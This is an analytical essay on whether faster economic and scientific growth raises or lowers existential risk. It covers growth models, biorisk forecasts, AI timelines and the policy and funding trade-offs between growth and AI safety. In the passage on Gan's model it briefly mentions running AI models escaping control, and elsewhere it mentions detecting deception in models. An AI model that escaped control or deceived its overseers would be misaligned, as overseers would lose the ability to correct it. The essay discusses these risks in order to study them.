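Ord's example assumes that speeding up progress either brings humanity's end forward or leaves its date unchanged. In a footnote he mentions another possibility, which favours speed. Each level of technology might carry its own yearly danger, so that moving everything forward a year removes a year of exposure. Bostrom calls this state risk, because it accrues for as long as the world stays in a given state, as with the danger from nuclear arsenals. Transition risk, by contrast, comes from developing something new and passes once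 the transition is over.

The economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment firm, have worked out what follows from state risk. Let A be the level of technology, v(A) the speed at which it is advancing at that level, and δ(A) the hazard rate, meaning the chance per year of an existential catastrophe. The total hazard humanity faces is then:

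∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A) ÷ v(A) dA

The probability of surviving indefinitely is e raised to minus this total. The second integral adds up the hazard across levels of technology instead of across years. Since speed is in the denominator, going faster lowers the total. If the next 50 years of technological progress carry a hazard of 0.2% a year, the chance of surviving them is about 90%. At twice the speed, the same progress takes 25 years and the chance rises to 95%.

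Faster growth may still make the next few years more dangerous, because riskier technologies arrive sooner. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask whether this creates an "illusion of risky growth", in which people see the yearly danger rising but not the dangerous years that faster growth has removed.

Standing still is the worst choice under these assumptions. If technology stopped at a level with a hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity would have an even chance of lasting about 700 years and no chance of lasting forever. In their December 2024 draft, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of returning the world to 1924. The yearly hazard might have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if they kept repeating the century, they would presumably not survive every standoff.

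Survival requires the hazard to fall towards zero eventually. If it never does, catastrophe is certain, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that speeding up can't make it any more probable. But speeding up could still make catastrophe happen sooner, and they acknowledge that acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy in some cases.

The result also applies only if the world stays ahead of where it would otherwise have been. A boom followed by a bust exposes people to more advanced technology for a while without bringing the safer future forward. This is a problem for research funding, because in Davidson's model the gain from a single burst of funding fades as ideas get harder to find. If technology is still making the world more dangerous, a gain that fades could slightly raise the total risk.

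A more basic assumption is that every technology speeds up together. Suppose that safety instead improves with time, however fast technology advances, because it depends on treaties or habits that take time to develop. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, the hazard is the level of technology, A, multiplied by a safety factor that falls as 1 ÷ (1 + t)², where t is time. If A grows like the square root of 1 + t, the total hazard over time is finite and humanity may survive. If A grows faster, like (1 + t)^1.5, safety doesn't keep up, so the total is infinite and humanity certainly won't survive.

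### Richer societies pay for more safety

Why would the hazard ever fall? Trammell and Aschenbrenner's answer is that safety is a luxury. Technology sets the most that people could consume, A, and society chooses to consume a share x of it. It gives up the rest for safety, either by spending on things like disease monitoring or by banning dangerous but profitable technologies. The hazard rate is:

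δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

Here δ̄ sets the scale, α measures how strongly technology raises the danger, and β measures how strongly sacrifices reduce it. They assume that β is larger than α, so a society can always become safer by holding its consumption steady and spending all the gains from new technology on protection.

A poor society gives up no consumption for safety, because extra consumption is worth a lot to it, so its risk of catastrophe rises as technology improves. People value their lives more as they get richer, as in Jones's models, so at some point the society begins to pay for safety and the risk starts to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the theory that pollution first rises and then falls as countries grow richer. The curve would explain why humanity might now be in a "time of perils", able to destroy itself but not yet rich enough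 to do much to prevent it. Faster growth brings the safer period sooner, and even the expectation of a richer future gives people more reason to protect it now. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, Clancy finds that the data are consistent with the general pattern of richer societies putting more weight on safety.

The December 2024 draft includes a simulation that starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. In the simulation, the annual risk of existential catastrophe is 0.1% today, peaks around 2049 and then declines, which gives humanity about a 65% chance of surviving from now on. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise this year's risk from 0.1% to 0.12% but improve the chance of long-run survival by 0.7 percentage points.

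If reforms raised worldwide growth by half a percentage point for ten years, the world would be about two and a half years ahead. By the same arithmetic, that would improve the chance of survival by nearly 0.2 percentage points. This would be a very large benefit by the standards of AI safety, where spending $100 billion to cut the risk by 0.003 percentage points is worthwhile even if only living Americans count. But the result is roughly proportional to today's hazard, and the 0.1% used here is an assumption, not a measurement, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose to match a figure the economist Nicholas Stern used in 2007.

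Under the simulation's settings, the hazard eventually falls by only 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve.

The argument also depends on γ, the curvature of utility, which Jones used to decide how much risk faster growth is worth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set it to 1.5. In their model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is greater than 1, because otherwise people never come to value safety enough compared with consumption. Davidson's and Clancy's estimates assume a γ of exactly 1, so an advocate who relies on them can't also use this model to argue that research makes humanity safe by making it rich. Economists have some evidence for values above 1, so the wealth effect may well be strong enough, but this is much less certain than the fact that faster progress takes less time to pass through each stage of development.

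### Danger from discovery itself

Hurrying doesn't reduce exposure to transition risk in the same way. Bostrom compares technological development to drawing balls from an urn, where most are harmless but one might be black and destroy whoever draws it. Drawing faster doesn't change how many are black. When Aschenbrenner shared the first draft of the model in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* with effective altruists in 2019, a reader compared the problem to deciding whether to walk or run through rain. Running keeps a person drier if the rain is falling, but if the drops hung motionless in the air, she would hit the same number at any speed.

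Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe this with an exponent, ζ. They suppose the yearly hazard is proportional to v^ζ, so the hazard for each step forward is proportional to v^(ζ − 1).

- If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference to the total, as with the motionless drops.
- If ζ is below 1, going faster lowers the total.
- If ζ is above 1, going faster raises it, perhaps because people who run several dangerous experiments at once learn too late from the first.

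The real world has both state and transition risk, so the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* looks for the growth rate that minimises total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that this rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". In a passage of the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they explain that a mixture of the two risks can make the safest rate finite, but that the rate is above zero as long as there is any state risk.

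A simple formula shows why. Suppose that crossing the next stretch of technology at speed v takes 1/v units of time. State risk then adds a/v to the total. If transition hazard rises with the square of speed, it adds bv. The total risk is:

a/v + bv

This is lowest at v = √(a/b). The table gives the total for a world where state risk matters more and for one where transition risk does.

| Speed (today's = 1) | a = 4%, b = 1% | a = 1%, b = 4% |
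|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16.25% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 8.5% | 4% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 4% | 8.5% |
| 4 | 5% | 16.25% |

At today's speed both worlds face a total risk of 5%, but people should double their speed in one and halve it in the other. People therefore can't decide whether to speed up just from knowing how dangerous the world is, or from knowing that the best speed is positive, since the best speed could be far below today's. 2PM, a business newsletter, goes much too far when it concludes that "the only direction that reduces impact is forward".

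Safety policy may also make acceleration more likely to reduce risk. If society is already making sacrifices for safety, faster development motivates it to make bigger ones. In the December 2024 draft, a brief acceleration then lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β ÷ (γ − 1). This limit is 5 in the draft's simulation, so acceleration could help even if the danger rose very steeply with speed. But the limit applies only once society has begun to make sacrifices, which happens around 2049 in the simulation. Until then, acceleration is harmful if ζ is above 1.

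The formula also assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments at no extra cost. This is true of monitoring sewage for new diseases, which helps no matter how many laboratories are running, but not of protective equipment, because each laboratory needs its own. AI safety includes both kinds of measure. A better method for reading a model's internal workings could protect every company's systems, but each new model needs its own tests.

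### Which case fits AI?

A reader of the 2019 draft tried to estimate how much danger would remain if growth stopped. Ord had estimated about a 19% chance of a human-caused existential catastrophe over the next 100 years. The reader subtracted the risk from AI, unforeseen technologies and some of the risk from engineered pandemics, which left between 0.3% and 4%. A defender of the model replied that today's risk is much lower than the century's average, and guessed that halting growth would reduce it only slightly, perhaps from 1% to 0.8% per century.

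Both can be right, since most of Ord's 19% comes from technologies that people haven't built yet. On these figures, an extra year at today's level of technology adds at most 0.04 percentage points of existential risk. If delaying everything by a year let safety researchers lower the risk from AI by more than that, the delay would make humanity safer overall. More people would also die in the meantime, as Houlden's analysis of pauses showed.

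Once powerful AI exists, it poses state risk as well. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the period between AI that can fully automate coding and AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. The longer a model runs, the more chances it has to escape control. Training a stronger model is also dangerous because nobody yet knows its properties, but that danger depends on how much more capable the model is, not on how quickly the company developed it. Slowing down therefore prolongs the risk from running existing models without by itself reducing the risk from training stronger ones. It helps only by giving safety researchers time to learn things that protect every later model.

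In Gan's scenario, delaying AI development to do safety research greatly reduces the risk of catastrophe. Development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk, a figure from the AI Futures Project. The safer plan starts by putting all of a company's computing power into safety research. Because that computing power doubles every six months, a company that starts development a year late can repeat the original path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, leaving the rest for safety. The risk falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of the AI services they would have received over five years. The 8% figure uses a lower productivity for safety research than Gan's central estimate. But that estimate also comes from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

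Gan's plan slows AI while computers keep improving, which is very different from slowing the whole economy. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), an early researcher on AI risk, argued that even general growth could be harmful. "FAI", or friendly AI, means a system that shares human values. He thought that building one would take a long series of insights, each depending on the last, while a dangerous AI could come from many people working on separate pieces at once with a lot of computing power. Growth supplies more people and computers, so it would speed up the dangerous project more than the safe one. This resembles the case in which safety improves as time passes but technology advances faster.

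Yudkowsky was asking whether a good person should take opportunities to help growth. He had thought of collecting his own ideas for raising growth in a post, but was reluctant to try things that would make everyone worse off if they worked. He wasn't recommending that anyone sabotage the economy, which he thought would have little effect and could easily backfire.

Christiano objected that the argument needed so many separate claims to be true that it had less than a 1% chance of being right. Yudkowsky answered that listing enough steps can make any event look impossible, even a moon landing. Another reader pointed out that chip research already had plenty of money while safety research had very little, so extra wealth might help safety more. Someone else worried that a stagnant society would be more bitter and less cooperative, and so a bad place to build powerful AI.

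Yudkowsky's claim that safety depends on long chains of insight is still plausible for the hardest theoretical problems. But much of today's safety work consists of experiments on existing models, and researchers can run many of them at once. These experiments need computers that growth helps to pay for.

The size of the effect matters more than this dispute. An extra half a percentage point of annual growth for ten years would make the economy about 5% larger. Gan notes that the computing power used to train AI has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. At that rate, if a 5% larger economy spent 5% more on computing, AI would reach any given level about 13 days sooner. If growth rose from 2% to Whitaker's 4% over the same period, AI would get there seven or eight weeks sooner. AI has also advanced very quickly during years of ordinary growth, which suggests that general growth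 isn't what limits it. Reforms that specifically help AI companies could speed it up far more.

Suppose a full year of extra safety research would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Losing 13 days of it would raise the risk by about 0.035 points. Counting only Americans alive today, at $10 million a life, that is a loss of about $1.2 trillion. An American economy that is 5% larger produces about $1.5 trillion more every year, so ordinary growth policy would easily be worth it. But a longtermist who gives even a little weight to the enormous number of people who could live in the future would conclude the opposite. If safety research is less productive, or AI companies would have wasted the extra days, the loss is smaller on either view.

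The wealth effect is also too slow to help much with AI. One of the model's defenders conceded in 2019 that if AI arrives within 50 to 100 years, the long-run benefits of faster growth may never materialise. The estimates Lashkari cites imply that a society 5% richer would pay about 2.5% to 5% more to avoid a given risk. That would be a small improvement if Jones is right that society should spend far more than it does now.

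### Rivalry between states

Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, objected to the 2019 draft for a different reason. The model treats the world as if one decision-maker were weighing consumption against danger on everybody's behalf, which Shulman thought assumed away nearly all of the problem. Such a world would have no nuclear weapons, since a single decision-maker would not pay for weapons to destroy its own cities. It would also have used what it learned from SARS to stop COVID-19 early.

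Countries have an incentive to leave safety to others, just as they do with asteroid defence. Politicians care mainly about their own terms in office, and each voter has only a tiny share of what is at stake. States also build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and getting richer doesn't remove that fear. Shulman argued that countries could be both very safe and rich if they solved these problems. If they can't, other factors matter more than their wealth.

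The strongest reason to doubt that growth will reduce the risk is that countries may fail to coordinate. Growiec and Prettner accept that the risk should follow a Kuznets curve unless something such as a lack of coordination prevents it, but a lack of coordination is what one would expect from countries racing to build AI. Wealth could even make the race worse, since a richer world would presumably be a bigger market. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms in a market above a certain size race to build AGI even though they expect to lose by achieving it.

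Aschenbrenner and Trammell have conceded much of this. In 2019 Aschenbrenner said extra spending on safety could well do more good than extra growth, given how poorly countries cooperate. Trammell suggested extending the model to compare faster growth with better international coordination. In their December 2024 draft, they warn that bad enough policy can reduce or even reverse the benefit of acceleration. They still think the policy failure would have to be severe and lasting to make slower growth safer.

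Their reply works better for state risk. Less time in danger is a benefit even if governments do nothing, provided that protective technologies speed up along with dangerous ones. Shulman's objection is much more damaging to the claim that richer societies will choose safety. Nuclear weapons support his objection, since the richest countries have kept them for decades. Rich countries did clean up their air and rivers, which is some evidence for the claim, but most of the benefits went to their own residents.

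Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say that their argument does not support people who oppose regulating dangerous technologies. In their model, growth makes the world safer largely because it leads to strict regulation sooner. The newsletter post *AI acceleration*, which presents faster AI as the solution to AI risk, draws on their paper, but its title suggests a much simpler conclusion than they have shown. An advocate who relies on the wealth effect has to welcome strict rules when they come, including rules for AI.

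### How much should the distant future count?

Many people who support growth don't rely on its effects thousands of years from now. Some of them discount the future. In Ord's ten-year example, moving everything forward, including the end, produces a net loss of 1 unit. A discount rate of 5% a year turns this into a gain of about 1 unit, because the nine better years come before the missing one. The break-even rate is about 2%. Ord finds this defence of progress troubling because it works only by neglecting the people who lose out. Cowen can't use it, because his case for growth depends on refusing to discount lives.

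Others doubt that the future is as valuable as longtermists believe. Harris (2023), in *Summary*, describes an argument by the philosopher David Thorstad. If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, humanity can expect to survive about four more centuries. Removing all of this century's risk adds only one century to that. The gain is astronomical only if the risk later falls to a very low level and stays there. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model is one of the few attempts to explain why this would happen.

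Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, objects that we can't predict how present choices will affect the very distant future, so such effects should have little influence on decisions about AI. The harm from delay is much easier to foresee, because people alive today will die of diseases that faster progress could have cured. Bostrom noted in 2003 that speed matters much more to someone who cares mainly about people who already exist.

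Barnett's scepticism about the next million years seems reasonable. Whether faster progress makes the long-run future better or worse depends on ζ, γ and the order in which technologies arrive, and nobody knows any of these well. If the long-run effects are this uncertain, an advocate for housing or better science funding can reasonably rely on the benefits over the next few decades, which economists can at least estimate.

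Scepticism about the distant future doesn't remove the risk from AI, however, because that risk may arrive within the next few decades. Shulman and Thornley, like Jones, argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the case for prevention doesn't depend on longtermism. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's slides suggest that caring only about the short term can even be a reason to slow technology down, because in their model faster growth can make the next few decades more dangerous while making the later future safer.

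## Can growth policies themselves add to the danger?

General economic growth probably brings powerful AI forward by only days or weeks, but a particular growth policy could add to the danger more directly. A grant might help biologists discover how to make a deadlier virus, and a new power line might supply a data centre. Clancy has studied the biological danger in detail. When he took charge of a grant programme to make science more effective, some colleagues feared that it might do harm. He told 80,000 Hours that he had thought faster science was obviously good, and at first found their doubts frustrating.

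He then came up with a scenario that made him take them seriously. Reforms speed up science by 10%, so after ten years it is a year ahead. A cheap method of genetic engineering, which almost anyone could use to make a pandemic virus, arrives in year nine instead of year ten. If AI that can defend against such viruses still arrives in year ten, the reforms have created a year of danger.

Clancy left the risks of AI itself out of his study because companies drive progress in AI, whereas academic scientists still make most of the basic discoveries in biology. But AI could make the biological danger worse. Biological weapons have been hard to make mainly because they require specialised skills, which people usually learn from one another in laboratories. An AI tutor could replace some of that training.

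### A year without science

Clancy asks what the world would lose and gain if all science stopped for a year and then resumed. He imagines a parent whose child will be born just as a "time of perils" begins. From then on, everyone has an extra chance, d, of dying each year in a disaster caused by engineered viruses. The parent can't prevent the time of perils, but can delay it by a year by pausing science.

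Without the pause, the child spends one more year in danger. If the child dies, the grandchild will never be born, so the expected cost is 2d lives. The benefits of a year of science take so long to arrive that only the grandchild enjoys them. Higher income makes the grandchild's life about 0.125% better, and better health adds about 0.261%. Science should therefore continue if:

2d < 0.125% + 0.261%

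So d has to be below about 0.2% a year. The health figure comes from life expectancy, which has been rising worldwide by about four months a year. Clancy credits science with 56% of that increase, or about ten weeks a year, which is 0.26% of an average life.

His full model covers everyone alive now or later. The benefits take 74 years to reach the average person, while an engineered virus could cross the world in weeks. The model also discounts the future by 2% a year for the chance that something, most likely AI, changes the world so much that past trends no longer apply. In his preferred version, science is worth continuing if the time of perils adds less than about 0.13 percentage points to each person's yearly chance of dying. At today's population, that would be more than 10 million deaths a year, about as many as *The Economist* attributed to Covid in 2021.

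### What the forecasters expected

The risk figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the same 2022 event that produced the 3% and 0.38% estimates of extinction from AI. Williams explains in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 14 of whom specialised in biological risk. They made forecasts alone, discussed them within their own group, then debated the other group, and could revise their answers at each stage. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2030. For some questions that nobody can check for decades, they rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts.

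The table gives each group's median estimate of the chance that an engineered pathogen will kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Biological risk experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |

Both sets of answers imply that the yearly danger will be higher in the 2030s and 2040s than in the 2020s, though Clancy calls this weak evidence because individual answers varied so much. He uses the answers to estimate a time of perils that starts around 2037. The extra deaths would be like another Covid every 48 years on the superforecasters' figures, or every two and a half years on the experts' figures.

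| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra yearly chance of death (d) | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Good done per dollar of science, ignoring extinction | 68 | 48 |
| Yearly chance of extinction | 1 in 625,000 | 1 in 4,375 |
| A pause is better if the future is worth more than | 19,000 years | 95 years |

The second row is in the same unit as Clancy's earlier estimate of 60 to 70. Without a time of perils, the return would be 69, so the superforecasters' risks hardly change it. The experts' risks lower the return by about 30%, but science is still clearly worthwhile.

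Including the risk of extinction changes the answer. The last row measures the value of humanity's long-run future in years of the whole world's present wellbeing. On the superforecasters' figures, a year of science is worth about 11 days of that wellbeing, or 0.03 years, but carries a 1 in 625,000 chance of losing the future. The benefit and the risk are therefore equal when the future is worth about 19,000 years (625,000 × 0.03). The experts' estimate of extinction risk is more than 140 times as high, so on their figures a pause is better if the future is worth more than just 95 years.

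Many people expect civilisation to last more than 95 years, but far fewer would confidently say it will last 19,000. Clancy mentions that Cowen once said he expected a population of around 10 billion to last for centuries but not for 50,000 years. On that view, the experts' forecasts give serious reason to worry about faster science, but the superforecasters' mostly don't. Somebody who sees even a one-in-a-trillion chance of settling the galaxy, however, could prefer a pause under either set of forecasts. The answer therefore depends on the probability and value of the least likely outcome in the model, and the evidence on both is poor.

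### How good are the extinction forecasts?

Williams reports that the organisers kept the questions about extinction from pathogens out of the main tournament because they worried that discussing them might produce dangerous information. Participants instead answered them in separate surveys before and after the tournament, without giving reasons. Only seven of the original 14 biological risk experts completed the second survey, and eight of the 14 were graduate students. The estimate that most shifts the result against science is therefore the median answer of seven people to a question that participants didn't debate in the tournament.

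The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. They put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 at 1%, a hundred times the superforecasters' figure. Yet their median forecast for the number of biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, lower than the superforecasters'. Williams suggests the experts may have been thinking of other routes, such as an AI releasing a pathogen, or may not have connected the two questions.

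Clancy prefers the superforecasters' estimates, partly because he suspects that pessimists are drawn to studying catastrophes. The participants who were most worried about AI also gave natural disasters such as asteroids and supervolcanoes a much higher chance of killing a tenth of humanity (0.14%, against 0.01% among the least worried), even though the risk from AI has no bearing on these disasters. He also notes that participants who were better at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower risks. In an older study, specialists' middle estimates added up to 2.75 biological attacks between 2013 and 2022, but only one happened.

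He puts the chance that the superforecasters are right at about 75%. Even if the experts are right, he sees a 50% chance that the dangerous discoveries have already been made, in which case a pause would come too late. If they haven't been made, he sees a 50% chance that faster science would lower the risk by producing defences sooner. That leaves about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk.

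Clancy doesn't multiply this 6% by the value of the future, because he distrusts models so far from historical experience. But six per cent of the experts' extinction risk is about 1 in 70,000, so a pause would be better if the future were worth more than about 2,000 years. This calculation leaves out the cases in which faster science makes extinction less likely, which could offset much of the harm. Still, a 94% chance that science is beneficial wouldn't reassure a longtermist much.

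### Later evidence

Clancy's colleagues on the biosecurity team at Coefficient Giving think the tournament's forecasts badly underestimate the risks of the coming decades. Berger and Oehlsen find that view unusually plausible, given the team's expertise and the evidence that has become public since 2022. They don't offer a replacement figure, so it is impossible to say whether the team's estimate would reverse Clancy's conclusion.

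The newer forecasts concern smaller disasters. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025.

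The experts also thought safeguards would help a lot. They put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. However, the sample may not be representative. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* points out that only about 3% of the 1,500 experts invited completed the survey.

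These forecasts don't change Clancy's result for ordinary deaths. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that AI help could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1%, which would mean about 12,000 more deaths a year on average. That is terrible, but the number would have to be nearly 900 times higher for Clancy's model to favour pausing science. The forecasts also don't make his conclusion about extinction any more certain, because an epidemic that kills 100,000 people is far from extinction.

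Results from the tournament's short-term questions support the superforecasters less than Clancy might have hoped. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored 38 of these questions and found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and that accuracy had no clear relation to views on long-term risk. Both groups underestimated AI progress. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. If AI is what makes biological weapons easier to build, this error matters a great deal, and three in four looks too confident.

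Researchers can move quickly to a new threat. Clancy notes that about 5% of new scientific papers concerned Covid after May 2020. But whether science can respond in time depends partly on governments. CGSR (2026), a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reports that the United States has stood down several of its biosecurity institutions and left the World Health Organization. Many experts now consider the country more vulnerable to biological threats than ever. Glenn Cross and Seth Carus offer a less alarming view in an article on CGSR's (2026) annotated reading list, arguing that advances in biotechnology don't automatically lead governments to start weapons programmes.

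### What if AI arrives soon?

Clancy's result for ordinary deaths depends much more on AI timelines than on when the time of perils begins. His 2% discount rate includes only a 1.6% yearly chance of transformative AI. A higher chance shrinks the benefits of science faster than it shrinks the danger, because the benefits take 74 years and the danger starts in 15. The table shows the results for the simpler version of his model, still ignoring extinction.

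| Yearly chance that past trends stop applying | Extra yearly mortality at which science breaks even | With superforecasters' risks | With experts' risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.15% | Continue | Continue |
| 5% | 0.014% | Continue | Pause |
| 10% | 0.0004% | Pause | Pause |

At 10%, though, the return per dollar of science falls from over 300 in this version of the model to roughly zero with the superforecasters' risks, or about −2 with the experts'. Short timelines therefore make ordinary science nearly worthless in this model, but at most slightly harmful.

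Even that depends on the very long lag. If everyone benefited after 20 years, as people in rich countries do, science at a 10% discount would break even at about 0.09%, well above both groups' forecasts. The model also leaves out any benefits of science that survive the arrival of AI. So the table is a poor reason to oppose science funding, but it shows that an advocate with short timelines can't simply quote Clancy's return of 60 to 70.

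### How much could a policy speed up AI?

*Grant Proposal*, a plan for testing how well AI can review research, mentions that human reviewers of Clancy's report raised a related concern, that he counted all the benefits of science but neglected the risk from AI. That risk may matter more than the biological one for the progress movement's wider agenda.

One rough way to compare policies is by how much computing power they add. If computing power sets the pace of AI and keeps doubling every six months, a policy that permanently raises it by 1% brings AI forward by less than three days. A 10% increase brings AI forward by 25 days, and a 50% increase by three and a half months.

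If a year of safety research lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point, as before, losing 25 days of research raises the risk by about 0.07 points. For Americans alive today, that is a loss of $2.3 trillion, so a policy that really added 10% to the world's AI computing power would need very large benefits to offset it. A policy that added 0.1% would cause about a hundredth of that loss.

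A slow policy may also take effect too late to add to the danger. A chip factory that opens in 2031 can't speed up an AI breakthrough in 2028. Someone who discounts the benefits of slow reforms because AI may arrive first should discount their effect on AI for the same reason.

### Policies that are nearly neutral

Housing reform probably has the weakest effect on AI. Cheaper homes would let more engineers move to San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, but leading AI companies pay their researchers so well that high rents can't be keeping many of them away. Lower rents might do more for safety researchers at non-profits, who usually earn less. Otherwise, housing reform affects AI mainly by making the economy larger, and that effect is very small.

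General research funding also has little effect on AI danger, at least over the next decade, because companies develop the leading models and most university research will take too long to affect them. Its effects over longer periods are hard to predict. Clancy told 80,000 Hours that video games created demand for cheap chips that do many calculations at once, while the web supplied a huge amount of digital text. Together, the chips and text made large language models possible, though hardly anyone would have seen video games or the web as a step towards dangerous AI.

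Funding only safe fields may offer limited protection. Clancy quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that attempts to keep military science separate from open science succeed for perhaps five years. However, Clancy points out that even a few years' separation could be valuable if transformative AI is near.

A campaign for more biology research funding can avoid some of the obvious dangers. Clancy thinks most science policy can ignore catastrophic biological risk, but he makes an exception for gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily. Berger and Oehlsen say that the United States plausibly neglected safety when it lifted its ban on funding such work in 2017. The government restored the ban in May 2025. Advocates can support both the ban and a larger budget for the National Institutes of Health. Coefficient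 Giving reserves part of its metascience money for work that should help biosecurity.

### Policies that could speed up AI

Public funding for AI and computing research is the growth policy that could add to the danger most directly, but private spending is far larger. Lashkari estimates that AI received about 1% of American GDP in mid-2025, which implies roughly $300 billion a year. If an extra $1 billion of public money bought progress at the same rate, it would bring AI forward by less than a day. If it were ten times as productive, because universities publish ideas that every company can use, it would bring AI forward by about nine days.

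The purpose of the funding therefore matters more than the total. A grant for more efficient training methods speeds up every developer, while a grant for detecting deception in models mainly helps safety. Berger and Oehlsen argue that companies already have very strong commercial reasons to improve their most capable models, but much weaker ones to make them safe or apply them where customers have little money. Their organisation has funded the Nobel laureate David Baker, whose laboratory uses AI to design proteins that can neutralise snake venom. That work seems unlikely to bring dangerous AI much closer.

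Skilled immigration may have a larger effect. Berger and Oehlsen fund work on skilled visas partly so that the United States and other highly productive democracies have access to the world's best AI researchers. An advocate who makes the same case to politicians can't also claim that the policy is unrelated to AI.

Suppose new visas gave leading AI companies 10% more researchers. If staff time makes up half of what limits progress, which would fit METR's findings at Anthropic, progress would be about 5% faster, and AI that was three years away would arrive about seven weeks sooner. The worldwide effect should be smaller, because many of these people would otherwise do AI research in their own countries. It should also shrink as AI takes over more of the research.

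But the same visas would admit safety researchers. If safety teams also grew by 10%, they would do about 5% more work in total before the AI arrived, even with seven fewer weeks. Whether that makes the world safer depends on whether safety research is limited more by people or by time. A visa programme that favoured safety researchers would add more safety work relative to the time lost, while one for nurses would barely affect AI.

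Faster permits for power stations, power lines and data centres could have an even bigger effect if electricity is what limits AI companies. A reform that let them run 10% more computers than they otherwise could would bring AI forward by those 25 days. If they are short of chips instead, extra electricity won't help them train anything sooner. They may also get round a slow permit by building in another state or country or by generating their own power. Any one reform would then have a much smaller effect on the world's computing power than on the local grid.

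Energy reforms differ in how much they help anyone besides AI companies. A new transmission line also serves homes and factories, and clean power has benefits that don't depend on AI. Berger and Oehlsen complain that America's environmental review law often delays or blocks clean energy projects, so fixing it would be worthwhile even if nobody built another data centre. A fast track for data centres, however, mostly helps AI companies. Supporters can reply that some of the extra computing power would go to safety experiments, but unless a rule or commitment requires this, the companies might use nearly all of it to build and sell more capable models.

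Subsidies for chip factories are harder to judge, because their effect depends on whether they increase the world's supply of chips or just change where chips are made. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. If an American factory replaces one that the same company would have built in Taiwan, AI doesn't advance faster. If it adds to the world's supply, AI companies can train larger models, but only once the factory is running, which usually takes several years.

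Moving chip production can still affect the danger. A war over Taiwan could cut off much of the chip supply and slow AI down, and factories elsewhere would reduce that slowdown. But they would also reduce the war's damage to the rest of the economy, and few people would want to rely on a war for AI safety. More usefully, a government with chip factories on its own territory may find it easier to track who buys the chips, or to tax them as Jones suggests.

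## Where does one more advocate or dollar do more?

Most growth policies change the danger from AI so little that they compete with AI safety mainly for people and money. The effect of one more person or dollar then depends on how much others are already doing. It used to be easy to argue for AI safety on the grounds that it was neglected, meaning that it received very little effort for the size of the problem. That argument is much weaker than it was even two years ago.

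### How much money each cause has

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) has the fullest count of charitable money for AI safety. It covers 13 funders, and their figures, many of them estimates, add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals count some money twice, because funders also give to one another, and exclude AI companies' and governments' own safety spending.

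More than half of the 2026 money comes from Coefficient Giving. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone. Some of these grants cover several years (the research group Epoch AI gets $68 million over three), so the recipients won't spend all the money at once.

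AI companies have far more money than AI safety philanthropy does. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that by September 2026, Anthropic had raised more than $130 billion from investors and OpenAI more than $180 billion. All the safety philanthropy expected for 2026 equals about 0.6% of their combined total.

Abundance advocacy has far less money than either. The American Prospect, a magazine critical of the movement, estimates that it gets tens of millions of dollars a year, according to Breakthrough Journal. The New Republic's *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem*, which is also critical, says that "hundreds of millions" are flowing to abundance organisations. It doesn't say over how many years, and it counts groups such as the Cato Institute that mostly work on other things. The lower figure seems closer for groups that work mainly on this agenda, since Coefficient Giving's Abundance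 and Growth Fund, half of which is Patrick Collison's money, spends about $40 million a year.

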